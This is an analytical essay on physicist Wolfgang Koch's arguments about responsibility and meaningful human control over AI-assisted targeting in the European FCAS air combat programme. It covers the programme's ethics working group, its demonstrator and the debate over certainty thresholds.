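# Wolfgang Koch on meaningful human control over AI in military air systems

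## Background to 2020: Koch, the Future Combat Air System and its ethics working group

Wolfgang Koch (born 1962) is a German physicist and chief scientist of the defence research institute Fraunhofer FKIE. He co-chairs a working group on responsible technology for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European air combat programme. He holds that AI in air combat should help people to perceive, decide and act, and that an identifiable person must always answer for what the machines do. He does not think this always requires somebody to approve each shot.

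### Koch's field

Koch earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Aachen in 1990, with a thesis on non-linear dynamics, according to the University of Bonn's *Curriculum Vitae*. He teaches computer science at Bonn and heads FKIE's department for sensor data and information fusion. His publications include a textbook on target tracking and well over 200 articles. FKIE is the German defence ministry's main consultant in its field and also works for the defence industry. Both roles are relevant to the working group's independence.

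Sensor data fusion means combining uncertain data from several sources into one estimate. Suppose a radar puts an approaching aircraft 10.0 kilometres away, give or take 0.2, and a second sensor puts it at 10.3, give or take 0.1. The usual method weights each reading by one over the square of its error, here 25 and 100. The weighted average is (25 × 10.0 + 100 × 10.3) ÷ 125, or 10.24 kilometres. Its error is one over the square root of 125, about 0.09 kilometres, which is smaller than either sensor's error because even the less accurate reading adds information.

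The calculation is valid only if the two errors are independent, the stated error sizes are right and both sensors are measuring the same aircraft. Koch says bad data "turns data fusion into confusion". If an enemy feeds one sensor false data, for example, the same calculation produces a wrong answer that appears precise.

### The aircraft and the problem of control

France and Germany decided in 2017 to develop FCAS together, and Spain joined in 2019. Koch and Florian Keisinger, who ran the FCAS campaign at Airbus, described the plan on the working group's website. From 2040 the new system would first join and later replace the Eurofighter and the French Rafale. Its central element would be a crewed fighter, accompanied by uncrewed aircraft called remote carriers. A combat cloud, the network and software that share and process data among all the aircraft, would give everyone in a mission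 the relevant information in real time.

Koch (2019) described the remote carriers more concretely in *FCAS*, a trade magazine article. Some would protect the pilot and draw attackers away, while others would fly far ahead, scout together and attack enemy targets. Dassault led work on the fighter, and Airbus led work on the remote carriers and the architecture connecting the whole system. The joint fighter project has since ended, but Koch developed his argument around this design.

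A pilot cannot read the raw output of a dozen aircraft. Software has to determine which radar echo and which radio signal belong to the same object, what the object probably is and how dangerous it looks. There is also little time, because a missile flying at 1,000 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in half a minute. In that time somebody has to observe, understand the situation, decide, act and check the result. Koch told the journal *Ethics and Armed Forces*, in the interview *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, that people go through these steps so quickly that they need machine support at each one.

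When software has found, classified and ranked a target and a pilot approves it within two seconds, the pilot has formally made a decision, but it is hard to say how much of it was the pilot's. Koch recognised this problem in 2019, when he warned of voluntary subordination to the machine and of blind trust, which he called a refusal to carry responsibility. He wanted systems that train their users' alertness.

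Koch published the working group's March 2019 concept paper with the same article. The concept paper, however, states that countering fast attacks, including those by enemy autonomous weapons, may require adjusting a weapon's degree of autonomy to human reaction times and the threat. The group was therefore aware from the start that human control might become less direct.

### In the loop, on the loop, and "meaningful"

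With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the weapon fires. With a human *on* the loop, a person supervises and can intervene, but the weapon may go ahead if they do nothing.

Neither term indicates whether the person understands what is happening. That worry motivates the demand for "meaningful human control", which means that people keep real, not merely formal, control over the use of force. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate with *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on UK policy that called for a duty in international law to keep "individual attacks" under such control. The words "individual attacks" specified what was to be controlled, but as the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, pointed out, the phrase "meaningful human control" then spread without them. People now use it for control over a weapon system in general,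 over its critical functions, or over each attack, and a government can accept one of these and reject another.

The term "autonomous weapon" also has no settled definition. The Red Cross defines it as a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments have their own definitions, and the *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of the UN expert group on such weapons (the GGE on LAWS), still had only a provisional one in December 2025.

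### The rules Koch started from

The German defence ministry (BMVg) set out Germany's position before FCAS in its 2016 *Militärische Luftfahrtstrategie* (Military Aviation Strategy). The ministry wrote that the principle of the human in the loop must hold at all times for uncrewed aircraft, "and thus" the operator must be able to intervene without delay. It added that these aircraft would use weapons only under human control, and only in missions that the Bundestag (the German parliament) had mandated for the purpose.

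The ministry's explanation of "in the loop" does not quite fit the term, because an operator who can intervene without delay may be on the loop rather than in it. An official could therefore read the 2016 rule as requiring a human to approve every shot, or only to be able to stop one. The ministry also wrote the passage for drones, in its section on reconnaissance. It discussed FCAS a few pages later, where it left open whether the new aircraft would have a crew.

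By March 2019 politicians had settled on a crewed fighter, and the concept paper applied the 2016 rule to FCAS. It quoted the rule's words about human control but left out the phrase "human in the loop".

The international starting point was a list of eleven guiding principles that members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted in November 2019. The CCW is the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. Ten of the principles dated from the year before. Under principle (b), humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under principle (c), the new one, interaction between people and machines should ensure that weapons comply with international law, and it may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2019)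 welcomed the addition. France and Germany promoted the list as a political declaration of their own.

Principle (c) suits Koch's approach well, since control exercised during design or mission planning could count towards it. It is also vague. In Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), Richard Moyes called it a placeholder, since "operational context" might mean one particular attack or merely that somebody will use the system at sea.

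Moyes had a harder objection to the principles on accountability. The chain of command can make a commander accountable for an outcome even when the commander is not reasonably responsible for it, because the institution allowed the system too much scope. Anyone whose case rests on a responsible person has to answer this objection. An air force can always name an officer as accountable, but it is much harder to make sure that the officer could have foreseen and prevented the outcome, which depends on design, training and orders.

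### The working group

Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE brought the group together on 26 September 2019 in Bad Aibling, Bavaria. Koch, Keisinger and the lawyer and software entrepreneur Yvonne Hofstetter presented the idea. Airbus's chief engineer for FCAS explained the technology, and a colonel from the defence ministry explained what the customer wanted. The talks after lunch covered geopolitics and international law, and the theologian Ellen Ueberschär spoke last, on the limits of new technology.

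The FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols*, the group's published record, names 21 participants. Five came from the defence ministry, three from Airbus, and one each from the Foreign Office and the foreign intelligence service. Most of the others worked at universities, research bodies or think tanks, among them Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University in Munich and Ulrich Kühn of Hamburg's peace research institute. The novelist Nora Bossong, the Catholic military bishop Franz-Josef Overbeck and the president of the intelligence service, Bruno Kahl, attended the October 2020 meeting. Koch gave a talk there on design principles, titled "Man-in-the-loop?"

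The public launch followed on 14 May 2020. In its press release, *Future Combat Air System* (2020), Airbus called the panel independent and said its task was to "define and propose" ethical and legal guard rails for the programme. Members would work unpaid and answer only to their conscience. Fraunhofer's president, Reimund Neugebauer, spoke of ensuring full human control "at all times and under all circumstances".

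Koch and Keisinger used almost the same words on the group's website. But in *Defence and responsibility*, a newspaper article from a month before the launch, they had called responsibility "more fundamental" than a human in or on the loop. They thought automated decisions were defensible where people react too slowly or there is too much data, provided that people have set the rules and can judge whether those rules fit the mission. They may have seen no conflict between the two statements, since they counted configuring the system as a form of control, but a reader who took "full human control" to mean that a person must trigger each attack would see one.

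The two men who chaired the group's discussion worked for organisations with a stake in FCAS going ahead, and one of them managed the programme's campaign. Janes (2020), the defence news service, described the group as a panel convened by Airbus, the programme's main German contractor. Keisinger and Koch wrote that the idea for the group emerged while Airbus and Fraunhofer, FKIE's parent organisation, were laying the technological foundations for FCAS. The group's mandate was consistent with these interests. It was to ask how to build FCAS responsibly, and the announcement mentions no power to stop or delay any part of the programme.

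The organisers did promise to publish agendas, participants and results, which is unusual for a weapons programme. Members did not have to agree with their employers or with Airbus, and several had professional reasons to be sceptical. It seems fair to treat the group as a serious internal forum with outside guests and to judge its advice on its merits, while giving little weight to its description as "independent".

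The working group was also a German forum, although the programme involved three countries. In April 2021 the organisers were still waiting to bring in French and Spanish members, according to the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting*. The published lists up to March 2023 include one Spanish officer and nobody from a French ministry.

### The 2020 paper on information fusion

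Koch set out the theory behind all this in a 2020 conference paper, *On Ethically Aligned Information Fusion for Defence and Security Systems*. He begins by limiting the scope of fusion research. It investigates what is technically possible, where the limits and risks lie and how people can keep control, and so supplies facts that any ethical judgement has to take into account. It does not consider whether anyone should develop such defence and security systems, and it does not have to assess the ethics of their use.

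His best illustration is a search at a railway station, where guards want to find someone carrying radioactive material for a "dirty" bomb. Gamma-ray detectors can register a nearby source and identify its type, but they cannot identify who is carrying it in a crowd. Cameras can follow people but cannot detect radiation. Fusing data from both over time links the signal to one moving person.

Koch's refinement is to track everyone without identifying them. Swapping two people's labels leaves the probabilities unchanged: p(x₁, x₂ | Z) = p(x₂, x₁ | Z), where x₁ and x₂ are the two people's positions and movements and Z is all the sensor data so far. Nobody collects biometric data until the radiation clearly belongs to one track. Koch's team built an experimental version, with people walking around detectors. The engineering gives ethicists a new fact, that such a search need not identify everyone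 in the station. Others must still decide how much suspicion justifies identifying a person.

The division of labour holds up less well for armed drones. Koch places them in a line of stand-off weapons from the slingshot and the crossbow to the cruise missile, and suggests that the German dispute over drones is about military force itself. He claims that drones in principle allow significantly more reliable reconnaissance and weapon control than other weapons, up to the final decision to engage. In his example, a roadside bomb has stopped a convoy, and the soldier directing air support uses drones to see where the attackers are and what damage a strike might do. The scenario is plausible, but Koch reports no trial that compares drones with anything else. He also writes that the ethical development of drones should "actively be encouraged" and that using uncontrollable technology is immoral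 in itself. These judgements may well be right, but they do not come from fusion research.

Koch's strongest points are his technical warnings about neural networks, which he calls "greedy, brittle, and opaque." They need more training data than armed forces usually have, tiny changes to an image can make a trained network mistake a panda for a gibbon, and their outputs come without an explanation. He would enclose them within algorithms built on explicit models of cause and probability, which engineers can inspect and test.

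Koch describes machines as giving cognitive assistance, which helps a person understand a situation, and volitive assistance, which helps carry out what the person has decided. A situation picture must also show what remains unknown, because nobody can act responsibly without knowing the limits of their knowledge. Koch also wrote that without public and verifiable checks on controllability and personal accountability, military AI on this scale would hardly be politically and socially enforceable.

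Koch discussed meaningful human control only briefly. He thought it should be understood more broadly than as having a human in or on the loop. "Accountable responsibility" seemed to him more fundamental, because fully automated weapons may be justifiable, "even necessary, in certain well-defined situations", which he did not list.

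## 2021 to 2022: why Koch puts a responsible person before a human in the loop

In 2020 Koch gave "accountable responsibility" priority over a human in the loop, but spent only a few sentences on it. He set out the argument more fully in a journal paper, *On Digital Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (July 2021). The timeline in Grohs and Koch's *Ethics by Design fuer FCAS* (2023) also lists a talk on the subject at a NATO research symposium that October. An essay for the Heinrich Böll Stiftung, a German political foundation close to the Greens, followed in December. *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, a paper on the working group's planned simulator, appeared in June 2022.

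### Somebody and something

Koch starts from a distinction between persons, who are "somebody", and machines, which remain "something" however sophisticated they become. He draws on the philosopher Robert Spaemann, and through him on Aristotle. A living thing has its own purposes, while an artificial thing's purpose comes from the people who made it or use it. In this sense, a missile homing on a ship has no aim of its own and carries out what somebody wanted.

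The word "responsibility", Koch adds, comes from the courtroom, where a person responds to a judge's questions about their own actions. Only a free person can do that. A responsible person must also be able to act well when the rules conflict or don't cover the situation, and Koch doubts that anyone can reduce this ability to a formula. A machine therefore cannot act responsibly or irresponsibly, and people who delegate work to it must still answer for the result.

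Koch makes this argument alongside appeals to natural law and a papal address to the Bundestag. A reader can reject those appeals and still accept the conclusion, because it also follows from the weaker premise that no court can question or usefully punish today's software.

Machines may still assist the mind and the will. Koch's best example of cognitive assistance is an hour of long-range radar data on two pairs of fighters practising air combat. Echoes go missing, false ones appear and neighbouring aircraft blur together, so nobody could read the flight paths from the raw plot. Multiple hypothesis tracking recovered precise paths by keeping several competing explanations of which echo belonged to which aircraft and dropping the improbable ones as more data arrived. The user understands far more than before, but cannot check the paths against the raw plot and has to rely on the engineers'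 account of the tracker's errors.

In volitive assistance, a commander makes what Koch calls an overall decision, and software turns it into commands for sensors, aircraft and weapons. Koch classifies the parts of this process by Aristotle's four causes. The commander's intention is the purpose, and the rules of engagement, the orders governing when and how force may be used in a mission, are the form. Algorithms produce the effect, and the available aircraft and weapons are the material.

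The size of an "overall decision" matters a great deal. "Fire at this launcher" is one such decision, but Koch's definition does not exclude "Clear this corridor of air defences", which could lead to twenty attacks that nobody considers individually.

Koch then asks who bears responsibility, for whom, and to whom. Those responsible include researchers, developers and certifiers, as well as the people who plan and carry out an operation. They are responsible for their own forces and the society they defend, but also for civilians and enemy combatants. They answer to superiors, courts, their own conscience and, for Koch, God. If an engineer certifies target-recognition software that performs badly in snow, the engineer is responsible for the villagers it might misclassify even before an aircraft takes off, and a court may ask years later what the engineer knew. Koch considers liability for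 damage insufficient, especially in military operations.

On the soldier's role, Koch draws on Wolf Graf von Baudissin (1907–1993), the officer who did most to shape *Innere Führung*, the leadership philosophy of the German armed forces. It treats the soldier as a citizen bound by law and conscience. Baudissin wrote in 1967 that the more lethal and far-reaching weapons become, the more the people behind them must know what they are doing. Ten years earlier, he had welcomed automation because it would free people for work that suits human beings. Koch likewise wants AI to take over routine and mass tasks without dulling its users' judgement.

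*Innere Führung* also has a model of delegation, in which a superior sets the goal, the time and the means, and a subordinate works out how to reach the goal and reports back. Koch (2024), in *Information Fusion for Defence*, an essay for fellow researchers, similarly writes that a human may delegate subordinate decisions to machines and remains responsible for doing so. On Koch's own terms, the two cases differ because a lieutenant is a person and answers for how they carry out an order. If a machine replaces the lieutenant, the superior or the engineers must take on that share of responsibility. Baudissin expected responsibility to move down the ranks instead, writing in 1954 that highly mechanised combat requires people to see and bear it "at many lower levels".

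### Past the human in the loop

So far the argument is compatible with human approval of every attack, since the responsible person could be the one who approves. But Koch went further in the journal paper, the December essay and the 2022 paper, where he repeated, with small changes, his 2020 call for a broader reading of meaningful human control. He now referred to fully automated "effectors" (weapons, or other means of acting on a target, such as jammers) on uncrewed aircraft, and would accept them in "certain situations".

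Koch wanted the ministry to reconsider its 2016 formula of a human in the loop at all times. By December, in the Heinrich Böll Stiftung essay, he was calling such wording misleading. In 2022 he added the condition that the design of the whole system must guarantee that a distinct "somebody" is always responsible.

The journal paper also gives the examples missing in 2020, namely defence against armed drones and approaching missiles. Koch calls these measures purely reactive. He argues that people still take part because they switch the system on and choose its parameters, so meaningful human control holds "in a broader sense". But these examples are much narrower than the principle, which Koch stated in the December essay without limiting it to reactive defence. A remote carrier that hunts for radar sites is also an uncrewed aircraft with effectors, and it is not reacting to anything.

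In the same essay, Koch reports a basic consensus in Germany and European partner nations that the final decision on the use of armed force must stay with a human, which seems to conflict with his principle. The two are compatible if the "final decision" is the decision to activate a weapon within set limits, but not if it is the last decision before the weapon hits a particular target.

His July remark about switching the system on supports the first reading. The essay points more towards the second, because Koch next describes an operator who must weigh the machine's recommendations, not just confirm them. He probably regards approval of each target as the normal case and automatic fire as an exception, which would be consistent. An air force would still need to know what makes a case exceptional, and the phrase "certain situations" gives very little guidance.

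In the 2024 essay Koch is more definite about who decides. He argues that some combat decisions must be automatic, and that people "beyond the operator in the cockpit" must then consciously decide on the system's design and use, and take responsibility for both. He still calls the operator the "human in the loop" because the operator can overrule the machine. The usual term is *on* the loop, since the weapon goes ahead if the operator does nothing. Koch had objected to the ministry's wording in 2021, but here he himself uses a term that normally implies stricter human control than he describes.

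### The frigate and the vehicle

Koch gave his clearest example in his 2024 interview with Ethics and Armed Forces. In it, sea-skimming missiles, which fly just above the water, attack a frigate on the high seas. Because of the earth's curvature, a radar 20 metres up can detect a missile flying at 5 metres only within about 28 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about a minute and a half, and a supersonic one may take half a minute. The ship's system therefore evaluates threats and assigns weapons fully automatically.

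The commander, however, switches the system on deliberately, and would not do so when arriving for Kiel Week, a festival on the Baltic coast. Other people have set the parameters beforehand, in mission planning, programme development and research. Koch said responsibility lies with the person who "uses, builds and designs" the machine, never with the machine itself.

The table lists decisions people would typically have to make at these stages, then replaces the missile with a vehicle with people in it.

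| Stage | On the frigate | If the target is a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Research and design | Engineers define what an incoming missile looks like and measure how often the system errs | They must separate military from civilian vehicles, and no sensor may show who is inside |
| Certification | Officials accept an error rate for stated conditions | An error may kill people who threaten nobody |
| Mission planning | Planners set limits for direction, speed and height | They must also judge how much harm to bystanders a target could justify |
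| Switching on | The commander checks what else is near the ship | The aircraft may find the vehicle later, in a place the commander has not seen |
| Engagement | The system fires unless somebody stops it in time | There is often time to ask a person, if the radio link holds |

The frigate is an easy case because very few harmless things approach a ship at that speed and height, and a missile has nobody in it. But missile defence can still go wrong. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a missile, but soldiers made the decision to fire. Schmidt (2021), in the journal of the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited think tank, concedes that leaving such decisions to humans may change little if the operator is badly trained. This supports Koch's view that a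 human in the loop is a weaker safeguard than it appears.

Koch's case for automatic fire is much weaker when the target is the launch vehicle. There is usually time for a human to decide whether to attack a parked launcher, unless it is about to shoot. The law also requires the attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Drawing on comments by the lawyer Tassilo Singer, Koch wrote in 2022 that programmers cannot currently translate this principle of proportionality into an algorithm.

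They could set a threshold, so that the system may attack only when it is, say, 98 per cent certain that it has found a combatant. Koch saw a difficulty with that too, because such a number might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable. A commander who switches the system on can know the error rate and answer for it as a policy, but nobody has judged the particular vehicle. That hardly matters on the frigate, because there is little to judge about a missile about to hit the ship.

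Fire-and-forget missiles with their own seekers have long been in service, and they are far from perfect. In 2024 Koch asked whether armed forces should replace them with AI-controlled weapons that people can use responsibly until the final effect. The argument for replacing them is serious if better recognition spares people whom an older seeker would hit. But a person has normally chosen an older missile's target before launch, and a weapon that searches for its own targets removes that choice.

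### "Meaningful human control" and "automation"

By 2024, Koch had lost some patience with the term "meaningful human control". When Ethics and Armed Forces asked him in an interview what it meant to him, he said it came from political science and could be interpreted as flexibly as any legal term. He is right, as the many official interpretations show. But his own position depends on that flexibility, because in 2021 he counted switching on a missile defence as meaningful human control "in a broader sense".

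General Ansgar Rieks, deputy chief of the German Air Force until 2023, was interviewed with Koch and liked the term "meaningful human control" more than Koch did. Rieks sees it as a responsible path between keeping AI out of weapons and using technology without limits. He proposed that ethicists study the technology and the operation and set criteria, and that a system meeting those criteria would be under meaningful human control. This is more useful than Koch's answer, provided that someone writes the criteria.

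Koch finds the word "autonomy" unfortunate and prefers "automation", since nobody calls a coffee machine autonomous for making coffee unaided. Koch (2021) had already noted that the Bundeswehr avoids "autonomy" because it obscures differences of degree, and had called it absurd to read the word as a technical "decision of will". Rieks defined autonomy as 100 per cent automation and called 98 per cent merely high automation.

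"Automation" is the better word for people who fear that weapons will develop wishes of their own. It does not answer the Red Cross, whose definition depends on human intervention, whatever the machine is called. Rieks's percentage does not settle this either, because the human two per cent could consist of switching the system on an hour before the machine picks the target.

### The responsibility gap

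Andreas Matthias named the best-known objection in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally answer for a machine because they can control it and foresee what it will do. If it learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to do either, and Matthias argued that it is then unfair to blame any of them. Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that fighting a war justly requires that somebody can justly answer for the deaths. The programmers may have warned of the risk, the commander could not predict what the weapon would do, and punishing the machine makes no sense, so Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

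Koch comes closest to answering Matthias and Sparrow in his 2024 essay, although he names neither of them there. He says that people decide in advance on the design and use, and take responsibility for both. But Matthias and Sparrow ask whether blame would be fair, and an officer can accept responsibility for a weapon and still be the wrong person to blame. Richard Moyes had made much the same objection to accountability through the chain of command.

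A stronger reply follows from Koch's premises, though he has not put it this way. He holds that the military use of uncontrollable technology is immoral in itself. If nobody can predict a weapon well enough to answer for it, that gap in responsibility rules out using it, and a commander who uses it anyway is to blame for that choice.

A user can predict what software will do without seeing inside it. Koch compares the user to a hunter who does not know what goes on in a dog's soul but knows from training and experience how to work with it. This reply means giving up some of the freedom he wants for drones and swarms, about which he told Ethics and Armed Forces, "you have to let the AI off the leash." He gave the example of an unexpected move with which an AI beat a master of the board game Go, and which a set of rules might have blocked. An unexpected move by a weapon would raise the problem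 Matthias describes.

The interviewer asked who would be liable for unforeseen damage in FCAS. Rieks pointed to civil aviation, which makes critical failures extremely rare and insures against the rest. Insurance compensates victims without finding anyone at fault, so it cannot satisfy Koch, who had written that liability is not enough.

Koch answered by citing a German law that would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. Germany's Constitutional Court struck it down in 2006, and Koch tentatively read the ruling as a ban on turning such decisions into an algorithm. The court's central objection was that the law violated innocent passengers' dignity by treating them as mere objects, and its ruling concerned peacetime. A pilot could not determine who is liable from either Koch's reading or the court's reasoning.

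Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven are more helpful to Koch. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) they set two conditions for such control, and neither requires a person to approve each action. "Tracking" means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. "Tracing" means its behaviour leads back to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

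The frigate can meet both conditions if its system reliably ignores a rescue helicopter and its commander knows the system's limits. A weapon that attacks vehicles fails the tracking condition if it cannot recognise a crew trying to surrender, however well the commander understands it. Koch's requirement for a distinct "somebody" who is responsible meets at most the tracing condition. He could adopt tracking as well, since he already wants reliable situation pictures and automatic checks against the rules, but he would then have to accept that naming a responsible person covers only half of what control requires.

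A last objection is that no single person has control. In the same issue of the journal, Jens Hälterlein and Jutta Weber discuss such weapons as "complex human-machine assemblages". In FCAS, one company might train the classifier, another build the data link, an officer set the thresholds and a pilot have ten seconds to object. Each may act reasonably, and someone may still be wrongfully killed. Rieks conceded much of this. He knew of aviation incidents in which it was extremely hard to trace responsibility to a single point, and he thought AI would force the armed forces to restructure their whole network of responsibilities.

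Giving the pilot a veto helps only sometimes. A remote carrier that has lost its radio link cannot receive the veto, and a human can also overrule a machine that is right. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, after one crew followed the air traffic controller instead of the automatic collision warning. Rieks said aviation learned from this that, when in doubt, the technology comes first.

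Koch says responsibility lies with whoever uses, builds and designs the system, which means at least three groups of people, but his 2022 condition requires one distinct "somebody". He could reconcile the two, though he has not spelled this out, by making each person answer for their own decision and one commander answer for the use as a whole. That would require records of who set which parameter and what they knew at the time. The commander would also have to be free to refuse a system whose settings they do not understand, even when the mission depends on it.

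## 2021 to 2024: the Ethical AI Demonstrator and decision support in targeting

In April 2021 the working group decided to build a simulator, the Ethical AI Demonstrator, to find out what people need in order to judge a machine's output, since they can't answer for it otherwise. Airbus contracted Fraunhofer FKIE and the Munich company Data Machine Intelligence Solutions to develop it, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*. Former fighter pilots also worked on it, and German Air Force officers helped settle the scenarios. The stated goal was to lay the foundations for certifying FCAS and approving it on ethical grounds.

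Koch told Ethics and Armed Forces that the demonstrator gives military users an idea of what AI can do in a given scenario, what it can "just about do" and what it cannot. Engineers learn where the design needs particular care.

### What the user sees

In the scenario, the user operates the sensors of a remote carrier flying ahead of the main force and looks for the SA-22, a Russian air-defence system mounted on a lorry. Koch and Grohs (2023) explain in *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS* why this is difficult. Crews may cover the weapons with a tarpaulin, and many civilian lorries look similar, as do lorries on the user's own side. An SA-22 needs about four to six seconds from acquiring a target to launching a missile.

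In *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator*, Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues (2023) described the version they had built. The user watches a synthetic video from Airbus's pilot training environment. Target-recognition software marks the objects it classifies as air-defence vehicles, and the user confirms or rejects each one or flags it for further investigation. A heatmap next to the video shows which parts of the image mattered most to the classification.

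Airbus supplied the recognition software as a black box, so the team chose LIME, a method that didn't require access to its inner workings. LIME is common in "explainable AI", the field that tries to make the outputs of such software understandable. It makes many copies of an image with different patches hidden, runs them through the software and fits a simple model to the results. If the score for "SA-22" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the gun barrels are hidden but hardly changes when the road is hidden, the heatmap highlights the barrels. If the heatmap highlights the road instead, the user has good reason to be suspicious, because the software may have learned where launchers usually park rather than what they look like.

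But a heatmap cannot show that the barrels are real. A good decoy would produce a very convincing one.

In 2022, Koch had planned a fuller dialogue. The user would see an enlarged image with the decisive features highlighted, and could ask which sensor had "tipped the scales" and how confident the system was in each. The user could also check the object against the rules of engagement, as far as fixed algorithms allow. The 2023 version has only the video, so there are no sensors to compare, and Osswald and colleagues describe no rules-of-engagement check.

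According to the minutes of the October 2021 meeting, published by the FCAS Forum (2021), the German Air Force had confirmed that recognising the target in this scene without AI was "hopeless". That is a good argument for using AI, but if users could not have recognised the vehicle themselves, their confirmation of the AI's result may be worth very little.

The answer depends on whether checking is easier than searching. Finding four launchers in a valley full of traffic may be hopeless, but a close-up of one marked lorry may quickly show whether it is a launcher, though perhaps not if a tarpaulin covers the weapons.

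### Reflective and normative assistance

Koch sorts the dangers into four groups. The first is corrupted data, from faulty sensors, programming errors, badly used training data or "data incest", which means counting the same information several times as if it were independent. For example, if two aircraft pass on the same radar reading of 10.0 kilometres, give or take 0.2, software that treats them as separate measurements will report an error of 0.2 ÷ √2, or about 0.14 kilometres, even though the second report adds no information.

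Algorithms can also produce artefacts (objects that do not exist) or have blind spots (real objects they miss). An enemy may take over a sensor and feed in false data. People may misuse a system, refuse to use it or trust it blindly.

"Reflective assistance" is Koch's name for functions that help the user question whether the situation picture is reliable, plausible and free of tampering. "Normative assistance" helps the user check a choice against the rules. Koch also wants the machines to detect and compensate for their own faults, which he calls "artificial self-criticism". This works only if the check is partly independent of what it checks. A second algorithm given the same false video may well produce the same result as the first, so another kind of sensor would usually provide a better check.

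The working group also searched the military decision cycle (observe, orient, decide, act, then assess the result) for ethically critical points. In the 2024 interview Koch called observing and orienting "perhaps less critical", although somebody still has to check whether the AI's picture is true. By then the group was looking at deciding and acting, using scenarios from the air force to provoke dilemmas and seeking technical ways to defuse them.

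The earlier steps seem at least as critical. If software mislabels a lorry as a launcher, every later safeguard will use the wrong label, even if the safeguard itself works properly. A rule check, for example, may correctly report that the rules permit an attack on launchers.

For the later steps, Koch's 2024 essay proposed software that quickly calculates the probable consequences of each option and the uncertainties. The software should also tell soldiers when their choice breaks the law or the rules of engagement, but he did not ask for it to block the choice. He wanted the operator to keep a "nevertheless", the freedom to overrule the system in a particular situation.

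### The hunter and the dog

Koch considers full explainability "an unfulfillable promise". Explanations can at best turn a black box into a grey one, so users need another basis for trust. He compares this trust to a hunter's trust in a dog, which rests on training and experience. In *How Can Responsible AI Be Implemented?*, Koch and Keisinger (2024) expect researchers to develop "dog-like AI" that is less risky than "predatory AI".

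The comparison leaves out that the hunter came to know the dog by watching it fail. A hunter can tell that a dog followed the wrong scent because it comes back with nothing, but the operator of a remote carrier may never find out that the "launcher" they confirmed was a vehicle carrying grain. Unlike a dog, a classifier can also start making different mistakes overnight, after a software update.

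Users would therefore need to practise on cases that include the software's errors, learn afterwards which errors they missed, and repeat the practice after major updates. A simulator is suited to this because its designers know what every vehicle really is. Koch wants to use the demonstrator for training, and this may turn out to be its most valuable use.

### Which rules fit into software

Some rules of engagement are easy to program. A no-fly zone, for example, is a set of coordinates that an aircraft can compare with its position. Koch thinks programmers could translate a large portion of the rules for carrying out a mission into code. He would start with an assistant that handles the simple rules and leaves the complex ones to a person, then let it take over more as operators come to understand and trust it. Measured error rates would be a better reason to hand over more, since Koch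 himself lists misplaced trust as a danger.

The duty to distinguish between civilians and combatants is harder to program, because software needs criteria it can observe. At the October 2021 meeting, participants considered whether a person is carrying a weapon as one such criterion. This is a poor substitute for the legal distinction, because a farmer with a rifle may be a civilian, and an unarmed soldier driving an ammunition lorry is a combatant. A system programmed to check for weapons would consistently apply a different rule from the one in law.

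Proportionality is harder still, and Koch thinks programmers cannot translate it into software. Software might estimate how many people are in a building and how far a blast would reach, but it has no unit for comparing their lives with the military value of a radar. Koch sees no technical solution for such value judgements. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), from the Hague think tank HCSS, warns that AI decision support continues a trend of turning these judgements into numerical thresholds. Its example is the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a figure for expected civilian casualties that armed forces use in assessing strikes.

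Koch was less careful about this in 2024. He told Ethics and Armed Forces that one can "already determine algorithmically what is compliant or non-compliant", and in his essay he calls for an automatic, instantaneous check of which options are legal. But if proportionality is part of the law and nobody can program it, no such check can establish that an attack is lawful. It can only find violations of the rules that were programmed. A user in a hurry could easily take a green tick on the screen for permission, when it should mean only that the check found no such violations.

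Anneken (2025), in work by the sensor manufacturer Hensoldt and another Fraunhofer institute, presents a chat-like assistant that helps an operator identify an eligible target while "implicitly considering" the rules of engagement. This related German design raises the same problem, because the operator cannot tell which rules the software applied if it applies them only in the background.

### Two errors in a hundred

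Koch worried that a certainty threshold might make attacking two civilians in 100 attacks seem acceptable. He named no threshold, but his example corresponds to one of 98 per cent.

If p is the probability that a target is a combatant, the chance of error is 1 − p. The expected number of errors is the sum of these chances over all attacks. For 100 attacks at exactly 98 per cent, it is 100 × 0.02 = 2. Targets with higher scores lower the expected number, so a 98 per cent threshold accepts up to two errors per 100 attacks on average. The actual number can be higher. If the errors are independent, 100 attacks at exactly 98 per cent have about a one in three chance of producing three or more.

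A threshold in software applies to every aircraft that runs it, so whoever sets it is making policy and should answer for it, even though human pilots make mistakes too. A known rate of two errors would certainly be better than an unknown rate of five. A participant in the 2021 discussion pointed out that an operator's choice always rests on probability, with or without AI, especially under stress or in fog.

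The law does not set a percentage of certainty at which a person may confirm a target, and the 2021 minutes record that rules of engagement never give a clear one either. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) rejects the common idea that an attacker is "certain enough" at a particular threshold, partly because that idea does not reflect targeting practice. One practical reason to agree is that a launcher about to fire on a crewed aircraft may justify acting on less certainty than a parked lorry does.

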